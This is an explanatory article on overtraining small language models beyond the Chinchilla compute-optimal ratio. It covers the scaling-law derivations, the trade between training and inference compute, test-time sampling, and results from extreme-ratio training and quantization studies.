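# Training small language models past the compute-optimal point to save on inference

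## What does the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule minimise, and what does a smaller model cost to train?

Overtraining a large language model means training it on more text than would give the best result for the same amount of training compute. Developers do it to get a smaller model, which costs less to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule recommends about 20. Overtraining is different from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones.

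A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Loss is the average error of the predictions, so lower is better. Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. For each token, the forward pass through the model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter and takes about 4 more. A whole training run therefore takes about C = 6ND FLOPs. Inference, which is running the finished model for users, needs only the forward pass, about 2N FLOPs per token, so halving N roughly halves the computation.

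### The Chinchilla law

Before 2022 developers put most of their extra compute into size. An influential law from Kaplan and colleagues (2020) recommended that a tenfold budget go to a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, the largest above 16 billion parameters, and reached a different answer. Parameters and tokens should grow in step, each by a factor of about 3.2 when the budget grows tenfold. They described the loss with this formula:

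L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to training runs.

A fixed budget has a best split because every parameter added takes tokens away. With D = C/(6N), a larger N lowers the first penalty and raises the second. A very small model wastes its data, a very large one hardly gets trained, and the loss traces a valley between them. Setting the derivative to zero puts the bottom of the valley where

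α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

At that point a 1% larger model and a 1% longer run would lower the loss equally.

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate which model size gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They took the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets, varied model size within each and fitted a parabola to the results. Finally, they fitted the loss formula to all the runs. The 20-tokens-per-parameter rule comes from the first method, which gives 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. As a test, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions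 in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. It does not account for inference.

### How firm the 20 is

The original paper's own estimates include ratios above 20 tokens per parameter. It estimated the best size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, and Chinchilla is at the top of that range. A 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have had about 60 tokens per parameter. The low estimate came from the paper's third method, in which the optimal ratio also rose with model size, from 27 at 1 billion parameters to 94 at 1 trillion.

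*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced that disagreement to a fitting error. Besiroglu's team recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made their optimiser stop too early. Hoffmann's team later confirmed this.

| Coefficients | E | A | B | α | β |
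|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Refit, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 2,085.4 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

At Chinchilla's scale, the published coefficients imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the other two methods. The refit also shows that Gopher had too little training data for its size. It gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, with limited size and limited data each adding about 0.08. It gives Gopher a loss of 2.00, with 0.05 from limited size and 0.13 from limited data.

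Later studies mostly support the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the model designs it listed. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 each time. They also distorted the counts deliberately. Adding a constant to every count, or skewing the counts of small and large models in opposite directions, affected the results more than other distortions because the best ratio then changed with the compute budget. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's law on two other datasets, corrected three technical choices behind it, and got a result close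 to Chinchilla's.

The parabola method also has a weakness, because the loss curve is not quite symmetrical. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, used the points from Meta's published Llama 3 experiments and found that this method overstated the best number of tokens by about 60%, compared with a direct fit of the formula. That error would waste only 6.5% of the training budget, because the curve is nearly flat around its minimum. For the same reason, choosing a moderately smaller model adds little to the training budget.

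The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on what the tokens contain. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the parabola analysis on a web-text dataset and on computer code, and again found that N and D should grow at nearly the same rate. This supports scaling D in proportion to N more than it supports the specific ratio of 20. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues (2024) in which better data favoured fewer tokens per parameter.

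The compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, trained about 1,300 models with coarser and finer tokens and found that the optimum for English stays at about 60 bytes of text per parameter. That is 13 tokens per parameter with the Llama 3 tokenizer, which averages 4.57 bytes per token, and nearly 60 when each character is a token. The optimum was around 96 bytes per parameter for Russian and Hindi, which need more bytes to express the same content.

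The evidence is thinner for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Czech and colleagues examined one such sparse model, trained on more than text, whose β was about 1.9 times its α. With exponents that far apart, the best number of tokens per parameter would roughly halve with each tenfold increase in compute, so no constant ratio would hold. This may not apply to sparse models trained only on text. For dense models trained on English text, 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable central estimate, though the best ratio could easily be half or twice that.

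### The price of a smaller model

The machine-learning researcher Harm de Vries, in *Go smol or go home* (2023), used the same law to ask how much extra training a smaller model needs if it is to match the optimal one. Start from the optimal N and D. Shrink the model to a fraction k_N of its size and multiply its tokens by k_D. For the loss to stay the same,

A/(k_N·N)^α + B/(k_D·D)^β = A/N^α + B/D^β

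At the optimum the size penalty is β/α times the data penalty, from the balance condition above. Dividing everything by B/D^β leaves

(β/α)·k_N^−α + k_D^−β = β/α + 1

and therefore

k_D = [1 − (β/α)(k_N^−α − 1)]^(−1/β)

Training compute is proportional to N times D, so the overhead is k_N·k_D − 1, which doesn't depend on N, D or C. Halving the optimal model's size therefore increases training compute by the same percentage at any budget.

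For a model half the compute-optimal size, the published exponents give 0.5^−0.34 = 1.266, so the bracketed term is 0.781 and the token multiplier k_D is 2.42. Training half the parameters on 2.42 times the tokens takes 1.208 times the compute, an overhead of 20.8%. At 30% of the compute-optimal size, the bracketed term falls to 0.583 and k_D rises to 6.85, for an overhead of 105.5%. The refit exponents raise these overheads to 25.9% and 161.3%.

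| Size, as a share of the optimum | Training compute, published coefficients | Training compute, refit | Tokens per parameter, refit, starting from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.03× | 1.03× | 37 |
| 50% | 1.21× | 1.26× | 101 |
| 30% | 2.06× | 2.61× | 581 |
| 25% | 2.89× | 4.47× | about 1,430 |
| 20% | 5.27× | 14.1× | about 7,040 |

Training a model slightly smaller than the optimal size takes almost no extra compute. The two sets of coefficients give nearly the same results down to half the optimal size, then diverge quickly, because under the refit extra data can remove less of the loss. Llama 3 8B's ratio would fall between the last two rows, at roughly 24% of the optimal size. Training a model larger than optimal also adds little compute. A table on the blog Educating Silicon lists a model of twice the optimal size as needing 15% more compute, with 43% fewer tokens.

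On De Vries's curve, LLaMA-7B, with 6.9 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, is about 57% of the compute-optimal size. By the formula, training a model that small takes an eighth more compute. SantaCoder, a small model for programming, is at 46%, which takes somewhat over a quarter more compute. De Vries concluded that both models could have been even smaller.

He also named a "critical model size" of about 30% of the optimum, where the overhead reaches 100%. The formula has no hard limit there, so he was right to qualify his first description, the least capacity that can reach a given loss, as "more like a region where you can expect diminishing returns". Shrinking the model by a further 1% at that size raises training compute by about 1.6% with the published coefficients and 2.4% with the refit, which a developer with enough users might gladly accept.

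The formula does have a lower limit on model size, at k_N = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α), which is 9.7% of the optimal size with the published coefficients and 14.6% with the refit. At this limit the bracket reaches zero and k_D becomes infinite, because the small model's size penalty alone equals the optimal model's size and data penalties combined, and no amount of text can make up the difference. De Vries meant a different limit, though the two are easy to confuse.

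The lower rows of the table may be unreliable, and only experiments at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters can settle how far to trust them. De Vries warned that Hoffmann's team had not fitted the law on small models with very long training, that equal loss may not bring equal abilities, and that long runs of small models can be harder to spread over many processors. The law's additive form may also add error. In one comparison, *Skaling* (2026) fitted several laws to a restricted set of runs and extrapolated far beyond them. The Chinchilla form had an error of 9.8, against 1.6 for a newer formula. When fitted to the full set of runs, the two had almost the same error.

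The calculation counts only the training compute and leaves out what the smaller model saves during inference. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) later added those savings to find the best model size for a given amount of inference.

### Other ways to trade training for inference

Overtraining is one of several ways to trade training compute for inference compute. In "Trading off compute in training and inference" (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of the research group Epoch AI compared five techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how much each technique can shift compute between the two, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

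| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a smaller model | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning (deleting parameters from a model) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search (exploring many moves before choosing) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 1 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 |

Villalobos and Atkinson gave no figure for the fifth technique, chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Overtraining and pruning use more compute in training to save compute at inference. Search and sampling usually do the reverse, letting a model trained with less compute match one trained with more by working longer on each question. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or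 inference, in exchange for an increase of somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a later example, in which a model with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science questions.

The overtraining row means using up to 16 times the training compute to get a model that needs a fifth of the compute to run. Villalobos and Atkinson counted only the range where the marginal exchange rate stays better than 6 to 1, so the row shows the limit of reasonable trades, not the average. Their analysis used Hoffmann's faulty coefficients, as Besiroglu and colleagues note in a summary on Epoch AI's site. Correcting the coefficients changes this row little. In de Vries's formula, 16 times the compute reduces model size by 0.8 orders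 of magnitude with the published coefficients and 0.7 with the refit.

Overtraining and pruning both work by reducing the number of parameters, so Villalobos and Atkinson expected little extra saving from using them together. Overtraining does combine well with tree search.

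## How far past that ratio does it pay to train once inference is counted?

Overtraining a small model takes extra compute once, but the model then saves compute on every token it processes. The best model size therefore depends on how many tokens the model will process in use. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, first posted in 2023, Nikhil Sardana and three colleagues at Databricks MosaicML added inference to the Chinchilla law. Their version includes inference demand (D_inf), the number of tokens a model reads and writes for all its users over its lifetime.

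### The inference-adjusted optimum

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed a training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that minimise total compute:

6ND + 2N·D_inf

The first term is training and the second is inference. Making the model 1% larger adds 1% to both terms, because N appears in each. A 1% longer training run adds 1% to the first term only. At the best split, both changes must lower the loss by the same amount per FLOP, or the developer could save compute by swapping some of one for the other. The larger model lowers the loss by 1% of α·A/N^α and the longer run lowers it by 1% of β·B/D^β, so these two quantities must be in the same proportion as the two costs:

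(α · A/N^α) / (β · B/D^β) = (6ND + 2N·D_inf) / 6ND

This simplifies to

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β · (1 + D_inf/3D)

With no inference, the bracket equals 1, which gives the ordinary compute-optimal condition. The 3 appears because a training token takes three times as many FLOPs as an inference token. Inference therefore uses as much compute as training once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as the model trained on. Demand far below that level barely changes the best model size and amount of training data. For 100 billion inference tokens, the best way to match a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model is to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times the data. Sardana and colleagues solved the equations numerically because they have no general algebraic solution.

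Savings grow with inference demand. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion inference tokens can train a 7-billion-parameter model instead and save 17% of the total compute. The smaller model needs about 1.24 trillion training tokens, or 177 per parameter, according to the formula.

A second case starts from a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and an expected demand of 10 trillion tokens.

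| | Compute-optimal | Adjusted for inference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 30 billion | 13.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 52 | 326 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.146 | 0.108 |
| Training FLOPs | 2.8 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Inference FLOPs | 6.0 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Total FLOPs | 8.8 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

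The smaller model's size adds 0.037 to the loss, and training on 2.84 times the data lowers it by the same amount. Training takes 29% more compute, inference takes 55% less, and the total falls by 28%. The condition also holds, since D_inf/3D is 0.75 and the size term is 1.75 times the data term.

The baseline in this example has 52 tokens per parameter because Sardana and colleagues used Hoffmann's published coefficients, which include the fitting error. With the 2024 refit, the baseline falls to about 19 tokens per parameter, and the best model for the same demand has about 11.6 billion parameters and 210 tokens per parameter. That ratio is lower than 326 but is a larger multiple of its baseline. The saving rises to about 43% because the baseline model trains on less text, so inference makes up more of its total.

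The refit also shows how much demand it takes to justify each step down in size. As in de Vries's formula, k_N and k_D are the smaller model's relative size and training tokens. Dividing the new condition by the old one gives the demand at which that size is best, as a multiple of the compute-optimal model's training tokens:

3·k_D·(k_N^−α · k_D^β − 1)

| Size, as a share of the optimum | Tokens per parameter, starting from 20 | Inference demand, as a multiple of the compute-optimal model's training tokens | Total compute saved |
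|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 37 | 1 | 4% |
| 50% | 101 | 6 | 24% |
| 30% | 581 | 62 | 59% |
| 25% | about 1,430 | about 200 | 69% |
| 20% | about 7,040 | about 1,560 | 77% |

Training on about 100 tokens per parameter is worthwhile at modest inference demand. Training on nearly 600 requires ten times that demand. For Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the condition holds at a lifetime demand of about 90 trillion tokens with the published coefficients and about 190 trillion with the refit.

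### From FLOPs to dollars

FLOPs are a poor guide to cost, because processors often sit idle during inference. A model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, which keeps the hardware about as busy as training does. But it writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step the processor waits for the parameters to load from memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training and reading input use 50% of a processor's capacity and writing output uses 1%.

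Quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, makes inference cheaper. With eight-bit numbers, the graphics processors in their example do twice as many operations per second. They assumed that this does not reduce quality. Their cost formula is

6ND·C_tr/U_tr + 2N·C_inf·(D_in/U_in + D_out/U_out)

where C is the price of a FLOP at full speed, U is the share of capacity in use, and D_in and D_out are the input and output tokens. They took 2023 rental prices of $1.50 an hour for the training chip and $1.10 for the inference chip. Requests averaged 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens, as in a large dataset of real chatbot conversations.

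On these assumptions, an output token costs about six times as much as a training token, and an input token about an eighth as much. The average inference token costs over four times as much as a training token, though it takes only a third of the FLOPs. Inference therefore becomes important at much lower demand than it would if we counted only FLOPs. For 1.5 billion requests, or about 430 billion tokens, the cheapest way to match the 30-billion-parameter model is to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 3.35 trillion tokens, which saves 17%. If we minimized FLOPs instead of cost, that much inference would hardly move the optimum.

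At 5 trillion inference tokens, minimising FLOPs gives a model with 16.4 billion parameters and about 200 training tokens per parameter. Minimising dollars instead gives 8.58 billion parameters and about 1,400 training tokens per parameter, and cuts the total cost from $10.8 million to $4.52 million. The refit coefficients would lower the ratio of 1,400 to around 900.

These results depend heavily on assuming 1% utilisation and answers three times as long as prompts, and neither assumption fits a large service for AI agents well. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models agents' requests as 25 or 128 input tokens for every output token. At 25 to 1, even with Sardana's prices and 1% utilisation, the average inference token costs about a third as much as a training token, the same ratio as the FLOP count gives. Large services can also achieve more than 1% utilisation. Epoch AI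 modelled Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Memory speed limited how fast the model could write output, but the operator could use the idle processors to read the next users' prompts. With about 870 simultaneous users, computation became the bottleneck instead. The dollar calculation therefore suits chatbots with short prompts and few simultaneous users, and the FLOP count is a reasonable first estimate for busy services with long prompts.

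### Do the assumptions hold?

A developer has to estimate lifetime demand before training starts, which *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (Bian, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls impractical. A rough estimate may be good enough, though. In the example above, overestimating demand tenfold wastes less compute than ignoring it. A developer who trains the 13.6-billion-parameter model expecting 10 trillion tokens of use, but gets only 1 trillion, uses about 17% more compute than the best choice for that demand. A developer who ignores inference, trains the 30-billion-parameter model and then gets 10 trillion tokens of use uses 39% more than necessary.

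The calculation also assumes that demand depends on a model's quality and not on its size. Sardana and colleagues note that smaller models answer faster and may attract more use. Lower prices could also attract users. Both effects would make the calculation understate the benefit of training a smaller model.

The weakest assumption is that inference takes 2N FLOPs per token. Bian and colleagues trained more than 200 models with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, comparing different designs at equal parameter counts. They varied layer width, the share of parameters in attention (the part that relates each token to earlier ones), and how many attention units share stored data. Their best 3-billion-parameter design produced up to 42% more tokens per second than Meta's Llama 3.2 model of the same size, with slightly better accuracy. They also found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B runs faster than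 its Qwen3-0.6B, which has the same number of layers and less than half the parameters. A developer can therefore make inference cheaper by changing a model's shape, without training on more tokens.

Attention adds work that 2N leaves out. The model compares each new token with everything already in the context, so this work grows with the length of the text. The model also keeps a record of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, which the processor must read from memory for every output token. Epoch AI estimated that if all of Nvidia's newest chips ran Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second worldwide with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000. Each output token took about 40 times as much hardware with the longer prompts, although the parameter count was the same. Halving N reduces the hardware needed for such long requests by less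 than half unless the cache shrinks too.

### Current demand

Inference demand has grown far beyond the levels in Sardana's examples. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's API, through which other companies' software uses Google's models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day. In May, Epoch AI cited an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers and found that demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the hardware's capacity to serve it was growing 3.4-fold.

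Those totals cover many models, but D_inf counts the inference tokens of only one. EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) reports that the model launched on November 18 and had passed 100 trillion API tokens by December 4. At that average rate, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B was, would process three times its training tokens in about a week.

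If the rate lasted a year, demand would come to about 2.3 quadrillion tokens. Suppose a developer expected that much use and wanted to match the quality of a compute-optimal 400-billion-parameter model, which would be trained on 8 trillion tokens. The refit gives an optimum of about 95 billion parameters and 180 trillion training tokens, or 1,900 tokens per parameter. This probably overstates the best ratio, since services can store the processed form of a repeated prompt and reuse it for much less than 2N FLOPs per token. The formula is also least reliable in this range. But 180 trillion tokens is 12 times what Llama 3 8B was trained on, and a developer with this much demand may run out of good text before extra training stops saving compute overall.

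### More attempts from a smaller model

So far the smaller model has had to match the larger one's loss. It can also be worse on each attempt and still give better results, if the compute it saves goes into trying more often. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, built this into what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They set one limit on training compute and another on the compute for answering:

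6ND ≤ C_train and 2Nk ≤ C_inf

Here C_inf is the inference budget in FLOPs and k is the number of attempts, so k = C_inf/2N. A model half the size gets twice as many attempts. The number of users is not in the formula because the second limit applies to each answer rather than to the model's total use.

They measured success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a question that the model gets right with probability p on each attempt, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Their first law adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

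L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now a loss based on pass@k, and G and γ come from fitting the formula to results. Since k falls as N rises, a larger model pays a penalty in lost attempts. With the training budget also fixed, the optimum is where

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β + γ · G/k^γ

The last term pushes the best model below the compute-optimal size, much as D_inf did in the earlier condition.

The second law predicts accuracy directly. Roberts and colleagues modelled the spread of p across questions with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on the loss. They modelled the spread because questions differ in difficulty, and putting the average p into the pass@k formula would overstate accuracy. Suppose a model has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, for an average of 10%. With ten attempts per question, a uniform 10% chance would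 give 65% success, but the true figure is 45% because more attempts don't help with the impossible half.

They fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from Porian and colleagues' earlier experiments and 21 were new, heavily overtrained models. They also fitted the laws to the 85 alone and used them to predict the results of the overtrained models. The loss-based law had an error of 2.8% and the accuracy-based law 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic. Both laws gave optimal ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter, and the law with the larger error gave the higher ones.

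The paper also compared the trained models directly, giving each a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9 FLOPs. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9% with about 27 attempts at each word, while the best compute-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, reached 27.3% with about 2. By the 6ND rule, the small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, compared with 286 for Llama 2 7B. The paper's appendix puts Llama 2 7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio, but the correct figure is about 14 times.

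Overtrained models scored higher than compute-optimal ones on all eight tasks, though some of the differences mean little. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were only 0.14% and 0.07%. The comparison was more informative after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task). With the fine-tuning loss computed only on the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ, another science test, and the best compute-optimal model scored 57.6%. Under the scaling laws, overtraining was still better after fine-tuning, but the optimal amount was smaller.

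Pass@k counts a success whenever a correct answer appears, even if nobody can tell which of the 27 answers it is. Tests can pick out a working program, and a computer can check a formal proof. Most questions to a chatbot have no such check, so a developer would need another way to choose among the answers, which the inference budget leaves out. The LAMBADA result is therefore best read as an upper bound on how much extra attempts could help in ordinary use.

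The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, but the forecasts extend far beyond them, to training budgets of up to 10^25 FLOPs. The compute estimate of 2N per attempt also ignores memory and context length, which matter more for 27 long answers than for 27 guesses at one word. Roberts and colleagues plan to test larger models and account for inference more realistically. For now, their experiments support overtraining most strongly for small models on tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably.

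## Do heavily overtrained models hold up when tested, quantized, fine-tuned or fed repeated data?

The savings calculated so far assume that the Chinchilla law holds far outside the range of the runs it was fitted to, most of which used fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter. Several groups have since trained models at much higher ratios and compared the results with its predictions.

### Training runs at extreme ratios

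*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* reports 47 training runs with models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, at 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. No run repeated any text. Longer training kept lowering the loss without a plateau, though each further reduction took many more tokens than the last. Average accuracy on a broad set of benchmarks improved along with the loss.

There is little evidence at the top of that range. Only the 150-million-parameter model was trained past 1,000 tokens per parameter, in two runs at 5,000 and 10,000. The 2.5-billion-parameter model reached at most 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run, at 20. The most extreme results come from a model about one-fiftieth the size of Llama 3 8B.

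The Chinchilla formula predicts a steady decline in loss even for models below de Vries's critical model size, so the decline isn't evidence against that limit, although Sardana and colleagues took it as such. The runs show that extra data still helps at these ratios, but they don't establish that a small model can match a larger one of any size.

The same team then fitted the Chinchilla formula to its own runs, first to only those with up to 100 tokens per parameter and then with the longer ones added. The table shows what the two fits imply. The last two columns come from putting the fitted exponents into de Vries's overhead formula.

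| Runs used for the fit | α | β | Drop in loss from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter, for 1 billion parameters | Extra training compute at half the optimal size | Extra training compute at 30% of the optimal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 6% | 19% |
| All 47 runs | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13% | 52% |

A scaling law fitted only to ordinary training runs overestimates the benefit of extra data. It predicts a drop in loss about two thirds larger than a law fitted to all the runs does, and its estimate of the penalty for halving the model size is less than half as large.

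Even the higher figure of 13% is below the 21% and 26% that the two sets of Chinchilla coefficients give, but the fits are too unstable for this to be good evidence that overtraining has little downside. Taken literally, the rounded coefficients put the compute-optimal ratio for a 1-billion-parameter model at roughly 280 tokens per parameter in the first fit and 7 in the second. No version of the curve matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well either, so the direction of the correction is more believable than its size.

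### Predicting large overtrained models from small ones

A developer planning a long run also needs to know whether cheap experiments can predict how it will turn out. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, rewrote the Chinchilla law for this purpose. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter, D/N. Since C = 6ND, the model size is N = √(C/6M) and the number of tokens is D = √(CM/6). If α and β are equal, which Hoffmann's results roughly support, the law becomes

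L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^−η) · C^−η

where η is half of α, and a and b are A and B multiplied by a constant. The term with a is the penalty for a small model, which grows with M, and the term with b is the penalty for limited data, which shrinks.

On a chart with logarithmic axes, the loss above E falls along a straight line as compute grows. Because the ratio M appears only inside the bracket, a higher ratio moves the line up but doesn't change its slope. Overtrained and compute-optimal models therefore improve at the same rate as the budget grows.

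Gadre's team tested a scaling law for overtraining on 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web datasets at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to five small runs, only one of them overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of two larger models to within 0.7%. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The five runs took about 300 times less compute than the 1.4-billion-parameter model, although that figure leaves out an earlier search through 435 small models for good training settings.

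Users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Gadre and colleagues found that the average error on 17 benchmark tasks follows

error = ε − k·e^(−γL)

where ε, k and γ come from fitting. By chaining the two formulas, they predicted the larger model's average error to within 0.05% and the overtrained model's to within 3.6%, using 20 times less compute than the larger model's run. Single tasks were much harder to predict. For the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, the prediction was off by 14% on LAMBADA and by 26% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. When the training text came from another dataset, the HellaSwag error reached 80%.

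Averaging probably helps because tasks that improve faster than expected offset those that improve more slowly. It also helped that the team kept only tasks on which a 154-million-parameter model could score at least 10 points above chance. The 0.05% error also depended on including a fairly compute-heavy 1.4-billion-parameter run in the fit. Without that run, the error rose to 10.64%. A developer can use this method to forecast a model's general performance, but not its performance on a particular task.

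Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) have since found the same parallel lines in a larger experiment. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares Transformers, the standard design for language models, with xLSTM, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The 672 runs covered models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The slope stayed between 0.047 and 0.050 for Transformers trained on 22 to 550 tokens per parameter, and between 0.046 and 0.047 for xLSTM models trained on up to 1,100. These slopes describe the total loss, including the part no model can remove, so they are smaller than Gadre's η and less sensitive to changes.

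Beck and colleagues got a better fit by raising the sum of the size and data penalties to a fitted power, instead of just adding them. This supports Sardana's finding that the original formula is too rigid to cover both ordinary and extreme ratios of tokens to parameters. Up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter, then, longer training lowers the loss predictably, and the main uncertainty is how much it costs.

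### Quantization

A lower loss at the end of training may not survive quantization. Developers often train a model with 16 bits per parameter and then round the parameters to 4 bits or fewer. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models and measured how much this rounding raised the loss. They described the damage as

δ = C_T · (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) · e^(−P/γ_P)

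where P is the number of bits kept per parameter and the other constants come from fitting. The damage grows with training data, shrinks with model size and rises exponentially as bits are removed. The exponents γ_D and γ_N came out similar, so the damage depends mainly on tokens per parameter. Kumar's team suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, which makes rounding more harmful.

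The quantized model's loss is the Chinchilla loss plus δ. More data lowers the data penalty B/D^β, by less and less, while δ keeps growing. The two effects cancel when

β · B/D^β = γ_D · δ

Beyond that point, further training makes the quantized model worse, even though the original is still improving. Solving for D gives the critical amount of data:

D = [β·B·N^γ_N·e^(P/γ_P) / (γ_D·C_T)]^(1/(β + γ_D))

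Each extra bit multiplies this limit by the same factor, so a model may be well past it at 3 bits and far below it at 6. In the experiments, the smallest models got worse with more data when heavily quantized. Larger models, which had fewer tokens per parameter, still improved with more data, but by less than before quantization. The main runs trained models of only 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens.

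Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute the cause of quantization damage. They point to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. They quantized hundreds of saved checkpoints from six families of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from quantizing it barely changed over nearly all of that period, then jumped when the learning rate fell.

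Those checkpoints show a correlation, so the team also ran controlled experiments. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on budgets of up to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was about the same at every budget. They then repeated part of Kumar's experiment. With the original schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, the damage again grew with data. With a constant rate and a short final decline, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one.

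Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think that a low learning rate lets the model settle in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss sharply. Their curvature measurements fit this explanation. They also found that higher peak learning rates gave models that quantized better at a similar loss, as did averaging the parameters of several checkpoints. At 3 bits, the averaged model beat every version trained with a falling learning rate, although it was worse before quantization.

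The amount of training data therefore does not by itself predict the damage, and a developer can reduce that damage by changing the learning-rate schedule. But the smaller model's damage still grew somewhat with data, and lowering the learning rate also reduces the unquantized model's loss. It makes sense to quantize trial checkpoints before committing to a long run, as Catalan-Tatjer's team recommend.

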